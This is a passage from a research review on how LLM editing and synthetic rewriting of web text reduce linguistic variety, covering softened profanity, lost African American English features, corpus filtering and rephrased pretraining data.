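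These findings appear to conflict with *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which claims that rewriting preserves meaning and reports that 87% of rewrites scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original. But these scores measure similarity across the whole text. Deleting "perhaps" or swapping "perks" and "cons" changes only a word or two, so an edit can score high and still change what the writer is committed to. Four members of the team also compared 20 pairs themselves and found almost no differences in meaning, but those were Reddit stories, which rarely argue for a position.

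The personal stories Van Nuenen studied show a subtler change of stance. Rewriting removed some causal words, such as "because", and added phrases like "looking back" and abstract nouns like "realization". The narrators sounded less caught up in events and more as if they had already drawn a lesson from them. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced some of these effects, but the model still removed causal words.

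Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Pangram's detector had classified 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated. To compare both kinds of review on the same papers, the team chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as fully human and one as fully AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews. The gap is 0.3 points, though the paper's abstract describes it as a full point.

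The reasons differed more than the scores. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to name clarity as a weakness, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. Differences in paper quality can't explain this, because the comparison used the same papers, but differences between reviewers might, since people who hand their reviews to an LLM may already be less engaged or less expert. The reviews also provide little evidence about editing, because the team selected only texts that the detector judged to be entirely AI-generated.

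### An older decline in academic English

Writing can also become more uniform without LLMs. Utami and Sasano studied traces of an author's native language in English research abstracts, such as a Japanese writer's use of articles. They trained classifiers to sort abstracts into eight groups: American and British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The test set contained 50 abstracts per group from each of three periods. The classifiers make more mistakes when native languages leave fewer traces, so their accuracy measures how much the groups differ.

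| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

Accuracy fell most between the first two periods, around when Google introduced neural machine translation in 2016. The later fall was not statistically significant. Utami and Sasano conclude that better translation and writing tools had been erasing these traces for years before ChatGPT, but acknowledge that changes in research topics and wider exposure to English could also have contributed.

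LLM editing can lower classifiers' scores by more than the small fall after 2022 suggests. When Utami and Sasano had LLMs rewrite every abstract, the classifiers' F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, dropped by 0.15 to 0.35. One classifier correctly labelled 56% of British abstracts from before 2016, but only 11% after GPT-4o rewrote them. It also labelled more abstracts from other groups as American. The classifiers were trained on unedited text, so a shifted average may again explain some of the drop.

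Real authors use LLMs less uniformly. Utami and Sasano cite an estimate that 22% of computer science papers contain LLM-modified text. Rewriting abstracts from 2016 to 2022 lowered the classifiers' scores by 0.16 to 0.29. If it had the same effect on 22% of later abstracts, the overall score would fall by only 0.03 to 0.06. With 400 abstracts per period, chance typically moves the difference by about 0.03, so the test was too small to rule out the effect that the rewriting experiment predicts.

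Chinese authors were an exception to the decline. One classifier recognised them about as well after 2022 as before 2016, and the other recognised them better after 2022. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use domestic LLMs that normalise English differently, but they have no data on which tools the researchers used.

### When writers adapt to the model

So far, the edited text is the only thing that changes. Writers may also pick up an LLM's habits and use them unaided. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research suggesting that this has begun to happen in speech. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out mathematically where it could lead. They describe a writer's style as a set of proportions, one for each linguistic feature, and update it in steps:

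next style = (1 − α) · current style + α · [(1 − λ) · preferred style + λ · LLM's style]

Here α is how quickly the writer adapts, and λ is now how strongly the LLM's style influences the writer's own habits. Each writer eventually settles at (1 − λ) · preferred style + λ · LLM's style. If two writers have the same λ, the difference between them shrinks to (1 − λ) of the difference between their preferred styles. A higher α only speeds this up. Complete uniformity requires λ = 1, so some variety remains as long as writers keep any attachment to their own styles.

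If all writers lean towards a shared LLM by the same amount, λ, retraining it on their output moves the point they lean towards but doesn't change the final differences between them. Personal models preserve more of those differences. If a fraction ρ of the new training signal for each person's model comes from that person, the differences shrink to (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of their original size. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at two thirds, writers keep 75% of their original differences, compared with 50% under a shared model.

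Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose λ for themselves. Conforming makes a writer easier to read, but it removes some of the contrast that makes other writers distinctive. If the benefit of conforming has a weight of 2, and loyalty to one's own style and being distinctive each have a weight of 1, every writer moves halfway to the LLM's style, although the group would be better off if nobody moved. Variety then falls to a quarter of its original level on the paper's measure. This result assumes that writers' quirks are unrelated to one another.

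All these numbers are illustrative, because Thejaswi and colleagues tested the model only in simulations and did not fit it to real writing. The model also treats rare language unrealistically. A slang word that the LLM never uses shrinks to (1 − λ) of its preferred share and stays there permanently, because the equations leave out the possibility that a rare word does not appear at all.

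## What LLM editing does to profanity and insults

When writing from scratch, LLMs rarely swear unless the prompt encourages it. They also tend to soften swear words and slurs when a user asks only for a paraphrase. Removing coarse language does not reliably remove hostility, because a lot of swearing is friendly and some hateful writing is polite.

### Models that rarely swear

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) compared 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 with LLM-written tweets on the same 11 contentious subjects, including abortion and Brexit. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each human tweet, and then four models wrote a new tweet from the summary in a "casual, social media style". The models did not see the original wording, so the comparison shows what they write from a summary, not what they would delete from an existing tweet.

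About 3.5% of the human tweets contained a swear word. Swearing was so rare in the LLM tweets that a tweet with a swear word almost always had a human author. Most human tweets had no swear words either, so their absence is weak evidence that an LLM wrote the tweet. The 3.5% figure depends on the word list and the choice of subjects. If swearing makes up 1% of the words on Twitter, as has been estimated, the share of tweets with a swear word is probably higher than 3.5%.

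The models could still swear. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on 800 or 2,000 other tweets that were mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter, at a cost of three cents for the cheapest model. The fine-tuned models swore at almost the same rate as people. A broader score for offensive vocabulary averaged 0.021 in human tweets and 0.009 in GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.021 after fine-tuning.

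In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), LLMs playing social media users wrote far more toxic posts when their instructions merely allowed swearing and insults. LLM-generated abuse still doesn't fully substitute for human abuse, because LLMs tend to repeat the same few insults, according to *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025).

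Slang followed a different pattern from swearing. The two GPT models used less internet slang than people, as Dawkins and colleagues had expected of all the models, but the two Llama models used more. The mix of words also differed. Llama 3 8B favoured "ppl" and "omg", while people more often wrote "lol" and "u". Fine-tuning reduced these differences. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) similarly reports that slang from models such as GPT-4o differed from dictionary slang and strongly favoured certain kinds of expression. A corpus of LLM posts could therefore contain plenty of slang and still misrepresent how people use it.

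Developers' published rules make clean language the default but don't ban swearing. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) includes a guideline against swearing that context can override, for example when a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI adds that a user's request to be roasted should generally take priority over its policy against abuse.

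Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a case in which a business has allowed Claude to curse and a later message, possibly from a user, asks it not to. Claude can comply because it would accept that request from anyone. Under the document's guidance, Claude should be more cautious with messages that try to unlock behaviour outside the defaults, so it is easier to stop Claude from swearing than to get it to start.

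### Softening without being asked

In the main experiment on this question, the model usually softened offensive text, even though a draft full of swearing could itself count as context that overrides the default. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 599 offensive or informal expressions from specialist dictionaries, with an emphasis on racial, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms. They found 23,347 sentences containing these expressions in a large web corpus and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one three times. The whole instruction was "Paraphrase the following sentence", followed by the sentence. It did not tell the model to remove offensive wording, as a developer would in deliberate detoxification.

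GPT-4o mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. To measure what happened in the rest, ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics graded a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. The four grades were:

1. formal or polite
2. informal, which included slang and dialect grammar
3. derogatory, meaning insulting or demeaning to a person or group
4. taboo, meaning profane or obscene

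| Original grade | Kept the same grade | Average change in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

Just over half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) became informal. The average change implies that roughly a sixth became formal and another sixth derogatory. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or formal. The figures also imply that about 43% of informal sentences became formal, which is consistent with the shift in register that van Nuenen found in personal stories.

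Some of this movement could be noise, because a taboo sentence is already at the top of the scale and any disagreement between graders can only make it look milder. But random disagreement should move about as many sentences up as down between any two grades. Ferrara and colleagues tested for this balance and found far more movement downwards (p < 0.0001).

The harder problem is that the study has no human paraphrases for comparison. A paraphrase has to use different words, and a person replacing a slur might also choose something milder, especially if no equally offensive synonym existed. Ferrara and colleagues also did not test lighter requests, such as correcting the grammar, which would leave more of the original wording. Their sentences came from a search for sensitive expressions, so the percentages may not apply to a post with a single "damn".

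Six open LLMs graded the same sentences as the experts. In three of the models' grades, taboo sentences fell by an average of 0.9 grades or less, compared with 1.7 in the experts' grades. The models' grades matched the experts' for only 35% to 52% of sentences. A large survey that relied on such models could miss much of the softening.

Generating new posts and paraphrasing existing ones could lower the overall rate of swearing by similar amounts. Suppose 3.5% of posts contain swearing. If LLM-generated posts with no swearing were added until they made up a third of all posts, the share would fall to 2.3%, even though no human swearing had been removed. If people instead had an LLM paraphrase a random third of the posts, and 15.6% of those with swearing kept it, the share would fall to 2.5%. The drop from paraphrasing would be smaller if people who swear online are less inclined to ask for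 a paraphrase, which seems likely.

### Profanity and hostility

Profanity is distinct from hostility, which depends on what a message says about its target rather than on its vocabulary. Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, with no mention of swear words.

People often use offensive words without hostility. Friends swear at each other affectionately, a victim of abuse may quote the abuser when reporting it, and members of a group may reclaim a slur by using it among themselves. One of Ferrara and colleagues' sentences opens with a homophobic slur, apparently as a greeting, and then asks about the risk of HIV from oral sex. It does not attack anyone. All three paraphrases removed the slur, and two replaced it with "individual", but one of the three kept the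 vulgar description of the sex act.

Hatred can also be perfectly polite. These invented messages show how the two come apart when an LLM tidies the wording:

| Original | Polished version |
|---|---|
| You drove four hours in the snow for my birthday, you bloody idiot? I love you. | Thank you so much for driving four hours in the snow for my birthday. It meant a great deal to me. |
| Nobody on this street wants your bloody sort here. | Residents of this street would prefer that people of your background lived elsewhere. |

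Polishing removes "bloody" from both messages, but the hostile one is still hostile. It also removes an example of "bloody idiot" as a term of affection, which would help a model learn that insults can be friendly.

The grades in *What's Taboo for You?* can't fully separate these cases because they reflect wording more than meaning. If a paraphrase dropped a slur but kept a racist claim, its grade could change from derogatory to informal. Even by this measure, about 41% of the derogatory sentences were still derogatory or worse after paraphrasing.

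LLMs can write polite hatred on request. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) asked models to compose hateful tweets in languages used in Singapore. When given no examples, three of the models (SeaLLM, Mistral and Llama 3.1) tended to produce "subtle, engaging, and seemingly appropriate toxic tweets". Because the models were asked for hateful text, this doesn't show how often ordinary editing turns open abuse into polite abuse.

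Political discussion offers some evidence that tone and content can change separately. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political comments became less hostile and less toxic after ChatGPT's release but more polarised in content, though polarised opinions are not necessarily hateful. Hostility also fell among comments that a detector classified as human, which the paper interprets as a change in how people write. However, detectors work poorly on short texts, so undetected LLM editing could also explain the fall.

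Toxicity scores can also rise because of words that have nothing to do with hostility. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested LLMs on news comments that most human raters had judged harmless. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. An edit that only replaced "you" with "they" could therefore lower a comment's toxicity score without making it kinder. This matters for studies of LLM editing because LLMs can cut many pronouns when they revise a text, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment.

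### Older and newer models

Some of the mildness of LLM text arises before chatbots are trained to be polite. For *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) had six LLMs write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles, much as Zamaraeva and colleagues did. An emotion classifier labelled 10.8% of the human paragraphs as fearful, compared with 8.3% to 9.3% of the LLMs'. For disgust, the figures were 9.4% for humans and 7.2% to 8.3% for the LLMs. The gap was smaller for anger in five of the six models, and all six wrote slightly more paragraphs labelled sad than the journalists did.

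None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so later training can't explain the difference. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suspect that developers filtered toxic text out of the pretraining data. The sampling temperature of 0.7 may also have contributed.

In recent experiments, LLM editing made some text less negative and other text more negative. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), GPT-5 rephrased doctors' written answers to medical questions. The share of answers that software rated "very negative" fell from 40% to 22% in one dataset and from 28% to zero in another. But in Abdulhai and colleagues' study of essays about self-driving cars, LLM revisions raised negative sentiment by 24% to 38% and positive sentiment by 37% to 54%. Human revisions typically changed each by less than 5%. Neither experiment measured profanity, which is presumably rare in medical answers and student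 essays.

The best recent evidence on swearing comes from Grok, a chatbot with looser content rules than most. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok on X between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic. It labelled 150 of these as obscene, the largest group, and 63 as insults. It found no threats or attacks on anyone's identity.

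Most of the flagged replies followed a cue from a user. One person asked Grok to translate a politician's condolence message in the style of Snoop Dogg, with curse words. Another swore at Grok, which answered with an accurate explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. Both replies contain profanity, but neither attacks anyone.

The 0.09% is probably too low, because X may have deleted the worst replies before Migliarini and colleagues collected the data. It also can't be compared with the 3.5% of human tweets that contained swearing, because one figure comes from a toxicity classifier and the other from a word list. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) did find toxic posts on a social network populated by LLM agents, spread across many moderately toxic accounts.

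The Grok data suggest that even a model with looser rules seldom swears unprompted, though it readily swears when the user does. An LLM that matched a draft's tone in the same way would keep more of the writer's swearing. It is uncertain whether current models do this, because the paraphrasing result comes from one version of GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024.

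## What LLM editing does to dialect

In tests, LLMs tend to continue dialect text in standard English. Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), also called African American Language. This tendency could affect editing, but the tests did not measure editing. Training corpora already contained little dialect before people began editing with LLMs.

### Rules, not errors

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) looked for five features of AAE grammar in recorded interviews. Three are the habitual "be", the omission of "is", and negative concord, in which two negatives in one clause express a single negation ("can't nobody tell you"). The other two are verbs without a final -s ("when he come down here") and "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("what they was doing").

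A grammar checker built for standard English would mark all five as mistakes, and correcting them can change the meaning. Changing "he be late" to "he is late," for example, turns a statement about a habit into one about a single occasion.

### A preference for standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models keep to a writer's dialect. The team took 17,479 tweets that an earlier project had linked to speakers of African American English (AAE), then had Gemini 3 Flash translate each into standard American English and back into AAE. The result, REAL-AAE, is the largest parallel corpus built from naturally occurring AAE. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the translations. The paper reports 91.3% "semantic agreement", which is how often the three speakers gave the same verdict on whether the meaning had survived, rather than how often it had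 survived.

The team then split each post into an opening and an ending, and tested six open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 14 to 70 billion parameters. One measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. After a standard opening, all six models predicted the standard ending better than the AAE one, as expected. They also predicted the standard ending better after an AAE opening.

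A second measure combined the probabilities into one score. If s and a are the standard and AAE openings, and S and A the corresponding endings, the score for each post is

[log P(S | s) + log P(S | a)] − [log P(A | s) + log P(A | a)]

A positive score means that the standard endings were more probable overall. The average score was positive for all six models and every class of AAE feature. It was highest for posts with distinctive clause structure, especially negative concord, and lower for posts with habitual "be".

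Dialect may not explain all of this preference. People wrote the AAE endings and an LLM wrote the standard ones, and machine-written text is usually easier for language models to predict. The tweets also contain irregular spelling and capitals. One AAE ending, "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", differs from the standard version mainly in these features. A fairer test would compare the standard endings with the machine-written AAE translations already in the corpus.

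The team also asked the models directly which ending better continued the post. After AAE openings, four of the six chose the standard ending 55% to 70% of the time. DeepSeek's model was evenly split, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time. These results are unstable. When the team split the posts at their midpoint instead, Phi-4's choice of AAE endings rose from 40% to 60%, which the paper attributes to missing or repeated words where the mismatched halves met. In a later test on 2,000 pairs, Gemma 3 chose AAE endings only 43% of the time, a 20-point drop that would be unlikely to occur by chance in a random sample. There is therefore stronger evidence that models assign higher probability to standard English than that they choose it when asked.

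### Steering a model towards dialect

The same team tried to reduce the preference by changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the difference in activations between the AAE and standard versions of 7,000 posts to get a "dialect direction". They then added this direction to four of the model's layers while it ran, without retraining it.

Steering made the models choose the AAE ending for an AAE opening more often, by 18 to 24 percentage points. Telling the models to treat the two varieties as equivalent raised that rate by only 2 to 6 points, and giving them four worked examples raised it by 5 to 10. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, raised it by 6 to 12.

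Even after steering, the models chose the AAE ending only 50% to 66% of the time, and the probability score fell by just 7% to 21%. The generated text improved more clearly. Three native speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better dialect match in 73.0% of comparisons and the unsteered version in 9.8%. They also found exaggerated dialect in 35.2% of the unsteered continuations but only 5.1% of the steered ones.

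None of these tests had a model edit a finished AAE draft. The closest evidence on editing comes from experiments on casual text. In Ferrara and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment, only about half of the informal sentences, a category that included dialect grammar, were still informal afterwards. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which models converting text between AAE and standard English often failed to preserve the meaning and tone of the AAE. None of these studies measured how much dialect survives a simple request to fix the grammar.

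### Recognising dialect and writing it

A model may recognise dialect well and still write little of it. De Timmerman and colleagues gave models 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers and asked whether each of the five features was present. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored up to 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. Without reasoning, it scored at most 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored at most 0.65.

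The team then had the models write the next turn in each conversation 50 times, without mentioning dialect. Gemini with reasoning, which had been the best at detecting AAE, used at least one of the five features in 5.0% of its turns, compared with 7.1% for Gemini without reasoning and 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini. The real speakers used at least one in 14% of their next turns. Because the sample had only 100 human turns, the true figure could be roughly 8% to 22%, which is still above all three models.

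The experiment may exaggerate the gap. To keep the content comparable, the team gave the models a one-line summary of what the speaker was about to say. The published example summary is in standard English, which may have made the models more likely to use it.

### Why generated dialect is a poor substitute

If editing removes dialect, developers could ask models to write more of it for the training set, but research cited by De Timmerman and colleagues gives some reasons for caution. One study found that telling a model to match a speaker's variety increased stereotyping. In another, African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognise African American English (AAE) and when they imitated it. In a third, AAE speakers rated chatbots lower as the chatbots used more AAE features.

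Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, found a more favourable response in a survey of 104 Black Americans about when an LLM should use African American English (AAE). Many wanted standard English in formal settings such as email, and many wanted to be able to switch between the two themselves. Respondents were more open to AAE in casual settings. A future corpus can therefore lose AAE through edits that each writer is happy with, such as when a user asks for an email in standard English.

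Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge continuations of interviews and tweets. The judges rated AAE from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral about as authentic as the human text, and did not find the generated text mocking or offensive. This is good evidence that a model can write a convincing passage when prompted well. But the result depended on text from speakers, because each prompt included two to five examples of real AAE. The dialect direction in the steering experiment also came from real tweets.

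Even if each generated passage is convincing, a corpus of them can lack variety. In De Timmerman and colleagues' experiment, a model's 50 versions of the same turn shared most of their short word sequences, partly because they all followed the same summary. Even a more varied model could only produce more examples of the AAE patterns in its training data, and it would have no evidence of how speakers use the dialect now.

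Training corpora already contain imitation AAE. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to judge texts in C4, a corpus built from a 2019 web crawl. The speakers judged that 51% of the texts they agreed had AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies' social media accounts, including one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents that software had classed as AAE overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are real language but not everyday speech. More generated dialect could further reduce native speakers' share of the text that models learn as AAE.

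### What filters had already removed

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Their dialect labels came from a statistical model of tweets and census data, so they describe the language of a page rather than the identity of its author.

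Deas and colleagues found that the list also lowered the frequency of every AAE feature they examined, and that sentences without "is" or "are" went from the most common feature to a much less common one. Their counts imply that the list removed about 37% of AAE documents, close to the earlier estimate. But AAE made up only 0.11% of documents without the list and 0.07% with it. Most of the shortage therefore comes from which pages are on the web and in the crawl, although a classifier trained on tweets may miss dialect in longer documents.

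Toxicity filters can add to the loss because the classifiers behind them often mistake dialect for abuse. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective scores and trained models on what was left. Their three thresholds kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They measured how well each model predicted AAE tweets and White-aligned tweets, but did not report removal rates by dialect.

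The model trained on unfiltered C4 was already worse at predicting AAE, with an average loss per token of 5.53, compared with 4.77 for White-aligned tweets. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct token, so a typical AAE token received less than half the probability of a White-aligned one (e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47). Filtering then raised the loss more for AAE than for White-aligned tweets. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) similarly found that methods for making models less toxic also made their text worse, especially when the input was in AAE or mentioned minority groups. They traced the problem to misleading patterns in toxicity datasets, not to the removal of pages from a corpus.

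LLM editing would add to these losses, but the two effects overlap. Suppose a filter keeps 58% of AAE posts, as C4's word list did, and LLM editing removes the dialect from a random tenth of all posts before the crawl. About 52% of the original AAE posts would reach the corpus in dialect, rather than 48%, because the filter would have excluded some of the edited posts anyway. Editing could also let some of those posts through the filter by removing the words that would have excluded them, which would add their content to the corpus without the dialect.

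### Small languages and dialects

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2026) argues that communities with little text online have the most to lose when models train on synthetic text. Generating text costs little, so the amount generated in a language may depend mainly on how many people use that language. Producing and collecting human text takes money and infrastructure. Suppose one language has 10 billion words of human text, another has 100 million, and people generate 50 million words in each. Synthetic text would make up 0.5% of the first collection and a third of the second. Speakers of the second language may still have a reason to generate text, because otherwise their language would become an even smaller part of multilingual corpora.

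This is a prediction, and it depends on how people use the technology. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that if synthetic text grew in proportion to existing text, it would make up about the same share of the text in every language. Current measurements can't settle the question, because the detector Visokay and colleagues used for their non-English estimate misses too much AI text.

Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment is preliminary. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure the perplexity (unpredictability) of sentences in several languages before and after adding generated text. The scores changed most for Swedish and Polish, neither of which is an obvious example of a language with little text online. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so its scores partly reflect how little of each language was in its training data. The paper gives the number of added sentences per language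 as 5,000 in one place and 2,000 in another.

Vanmassenhove makes a similar argument, based partly on earlier experiments with machine translation. In those experiments, systems translating the English word "president" into French favoured the masculine "président" over the feminine "présidente". After repeated training on translated text, the feminine plural "présidentes", a correct but rare form, disappeared altogether. Vanmassenhove also states an assumption that small languages lose more, but this result doesn't show that, because French is a large language.

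Dialects may be more exposed than small languages in one respect. Jarvis and colleagues point out that users often tell a multilingual model which language to write in, which could slow the loss of smaller languages. Someone who writes in AAE seldom names the dialect, and the continuation tests suggest the model will often answer in standard English.

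## Rewriting web text on purpose for pretraining

Developers also use LLMs to rewrite crawled pages, and the effect on rare language depends largely on whether they keep the originals in the training mix.

### From web page to training example

Most projects of this kind share a basic procedure. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, carried it out as follows:

1. **Choose the documents.** They started with web pages that had passed rule-based filters for spam, length and repetition, but not the stricter quality classifier that keeps only the top tenth.
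2. **Prompt an LLM to rewrite each one.** Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, first worked out what the page was trying to do and then wrote an improved version.
3. **Filter the results.** A small classifier scored the rewrites, and the team kept the best 10%.
4. **Mix them with original text.** The final training set contained equal amounts of rewrites and top-scoring original pages.

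This prompt tells the LLM to treat the page as a rough draft, so it can add facts and fill gaps. Other methods ask only for a change of style, for example into an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. These methods usually use a much smaller LLM, because rewriting hundreds of millions of pages takes a lot of compute.

The filter in step 3 can remove some of the casual language that the LLM kept. Nguyen and colleagues trained their classifier to favour text that resembled chatbot instruction data and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm 5", a question-and-answer forum. A rewrite that kept a writer's slang and swearing would probably score poorly.

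About 82% of the rewrites in the final mix came from pages that the usual quality filter would have discarded. Rewriting can therefore keep the subject matter of a messy forum thread that would otherwise have been dropped, but it does so in the LLM's wording, so the thread's rare words and phrasings may still be lost.

### Why developers do it

Developers rewrite web text mainly because good text is scarce. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers who want the best results may throw away up to 99% of a crawl, and repeating what is left brings diminishing returns after about four passes. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition with rewriting using bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte (roughly, each character) of a text, so lower is better. A model with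 3 billion parameters that read the same 5 billion tokens 24 times finished at 1.512. With the same computing budget, a model trained on a mix containing 47% rewrites reached 1.178.

The method dates from 2024, when Pratyush Maini and colleagues published *Rephrasing the Web*. Earlier synthetic corpora had relied on large models to write textbooks and stories from scratch, which was expensive and limited the text to the generator's knowledge. Maini's team instead had smaller models restate existing web pages in set styles, and trained new models on both the originals and the rewrites. DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, credits rephrasing with making pretraining more than three times as fast. The paper lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have since reported using rephrased data or benefiting from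 it.

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, describes its rewriting method, BeyondWeb, in a report. The method turns web pages into questions and answers, gives them a more instructional tone, or restructures them to pack in more information. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.7% on 14 standard tests after training with BeyondWeb, compared with 56.6% after training on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. Rewriting may not account for the whole gap, because the pages DatologyAI rewrote were high-quality ones selected from a different corpus.

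BeyondWeb aims partly to change the balance of registers. DatologyAI found that only 2.7% of web data was conversational, although chat is one of the main uses of LLMs. Adding conversational text helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. Conversations written by an LLM may contain little of the slang and swearing that people use.

FinePhrase, a public dataset from 2026, has a narrower range of styles. According to Roberts and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, as lists of frequently asked questions, tables, tutorials and mathematical explanations. There are about 338 million rewrites in each style. Text in these formats seldom needs dialect or swearing, and the source pages contain little of either.

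Rewrites work best as a supplement to original text. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters did worse on average when trained only on rewrites than when trained only on the best original pages. Mixing the two raised the average score across 22 tasks by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points, with the largest gain at 7 billion parameters. Those tasks test knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, so they would be a poor way to detect a loss of slang.

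### What happens to variety

Rewritten text is less varied than the web text it supplements. Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in samples of equal length. The original pages had the most, followed by their rewrites, which had slightly more than three other kinds of synthetic text. But typos and stray menu items also create unusual word pairs, so some of the lost variety is probably noise that the rewriting removed.

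Keeping the originals in the training data prevents rare forms from vanishing, but a model may still see them less often. Nguyen and colleagues trained their smallest models on 28.8 billion tokens in total, either as four passes over 7.2 billion tokens of original text or as two passes over 14.4 billion tokens, half original and half rewritten. A slang word that survived only in the originals would therefore appear half as often when training included rewrites.

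Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried to reduce the loss by training the rewriter. Their system, SynPro, applies reinforcement learning to a rewriter with about 1 billion parameters, rewarding rewrites that are well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model being pretrained. A rephrasing earns the faithfulness reward only if its meaning is close enough to the original's, its structure matches, and it is no more than 1.25 times as long.

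Yu and Xiong checked whether the rephrasings kept the range of the originals by converting 500 texts and their rephrasings into numerical representations of meaning and sorting them into eight clusters. With SynPro, 99.2% of the rephrasings fell in the same cluster as their originals, compared with 42.2% for the same model before this training.

Eight clusters can capture only broad differences in subject. The two versions of the complaint about the landlord's broken heater would almost certainly fall into the same cluster, although the second has lost its dialect, its swearing and its accusation. The 99.2% is good evidence that SynPro keeps to the topic, but very little evidence about whether it preserves the wording.

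In a second test, more relevant to rare language, Yu and Xiong measured the perplexity of the originals and the rewrites with a model trained only on original web text. The untrained rewriter's output had lower perplexity with a narrower spread than the originals, and it lacked their long tail of hard-to-predict text. SynPro's output came much closer to the original distribution but did not match it. Yu and Xiong suggest that model-generated text may have inherent characteristics that limit its diversity.

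The perplexity tail contains corrupted text as well as rare language, though. In one of Yu and Xiong's examples, web scraping had dropped a chemical name into the middle of a sentence, and SynPro improved the text by removing it. The source corpus had also been through a strict quality filter, so it probably had little slang left to lose. Someone would need to look at which texts moved to find out how much of the remaining gap is real language.

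### Predicting slang and dialect

If rewrites crowd out rare language, models trained on them should predict informal text less well. In Roberts and colleagues' largest experiment, they mostly predicted it better. The team trained four models of 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each, with FinePhrase rewrites making up 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% of the total. The rest came from FineWeb-Edu, from which the team had removed everything crawled since the start of 2023 to limit machine-written text. They then measured bits per byte on 16 kinds of text, including these:

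| Text | No rewrites | 32% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 2.591 | 2.453 | 2.459 | 2.580 |
| 4chan, an anonymous forum | 1.162 | 1.023 | 1.034 | 1.143 |
| Gab, a social network | 1.719 | 1.579 | 1.590 | 1.658 |
| 100 Reddit forums | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.026 | 1.066 |
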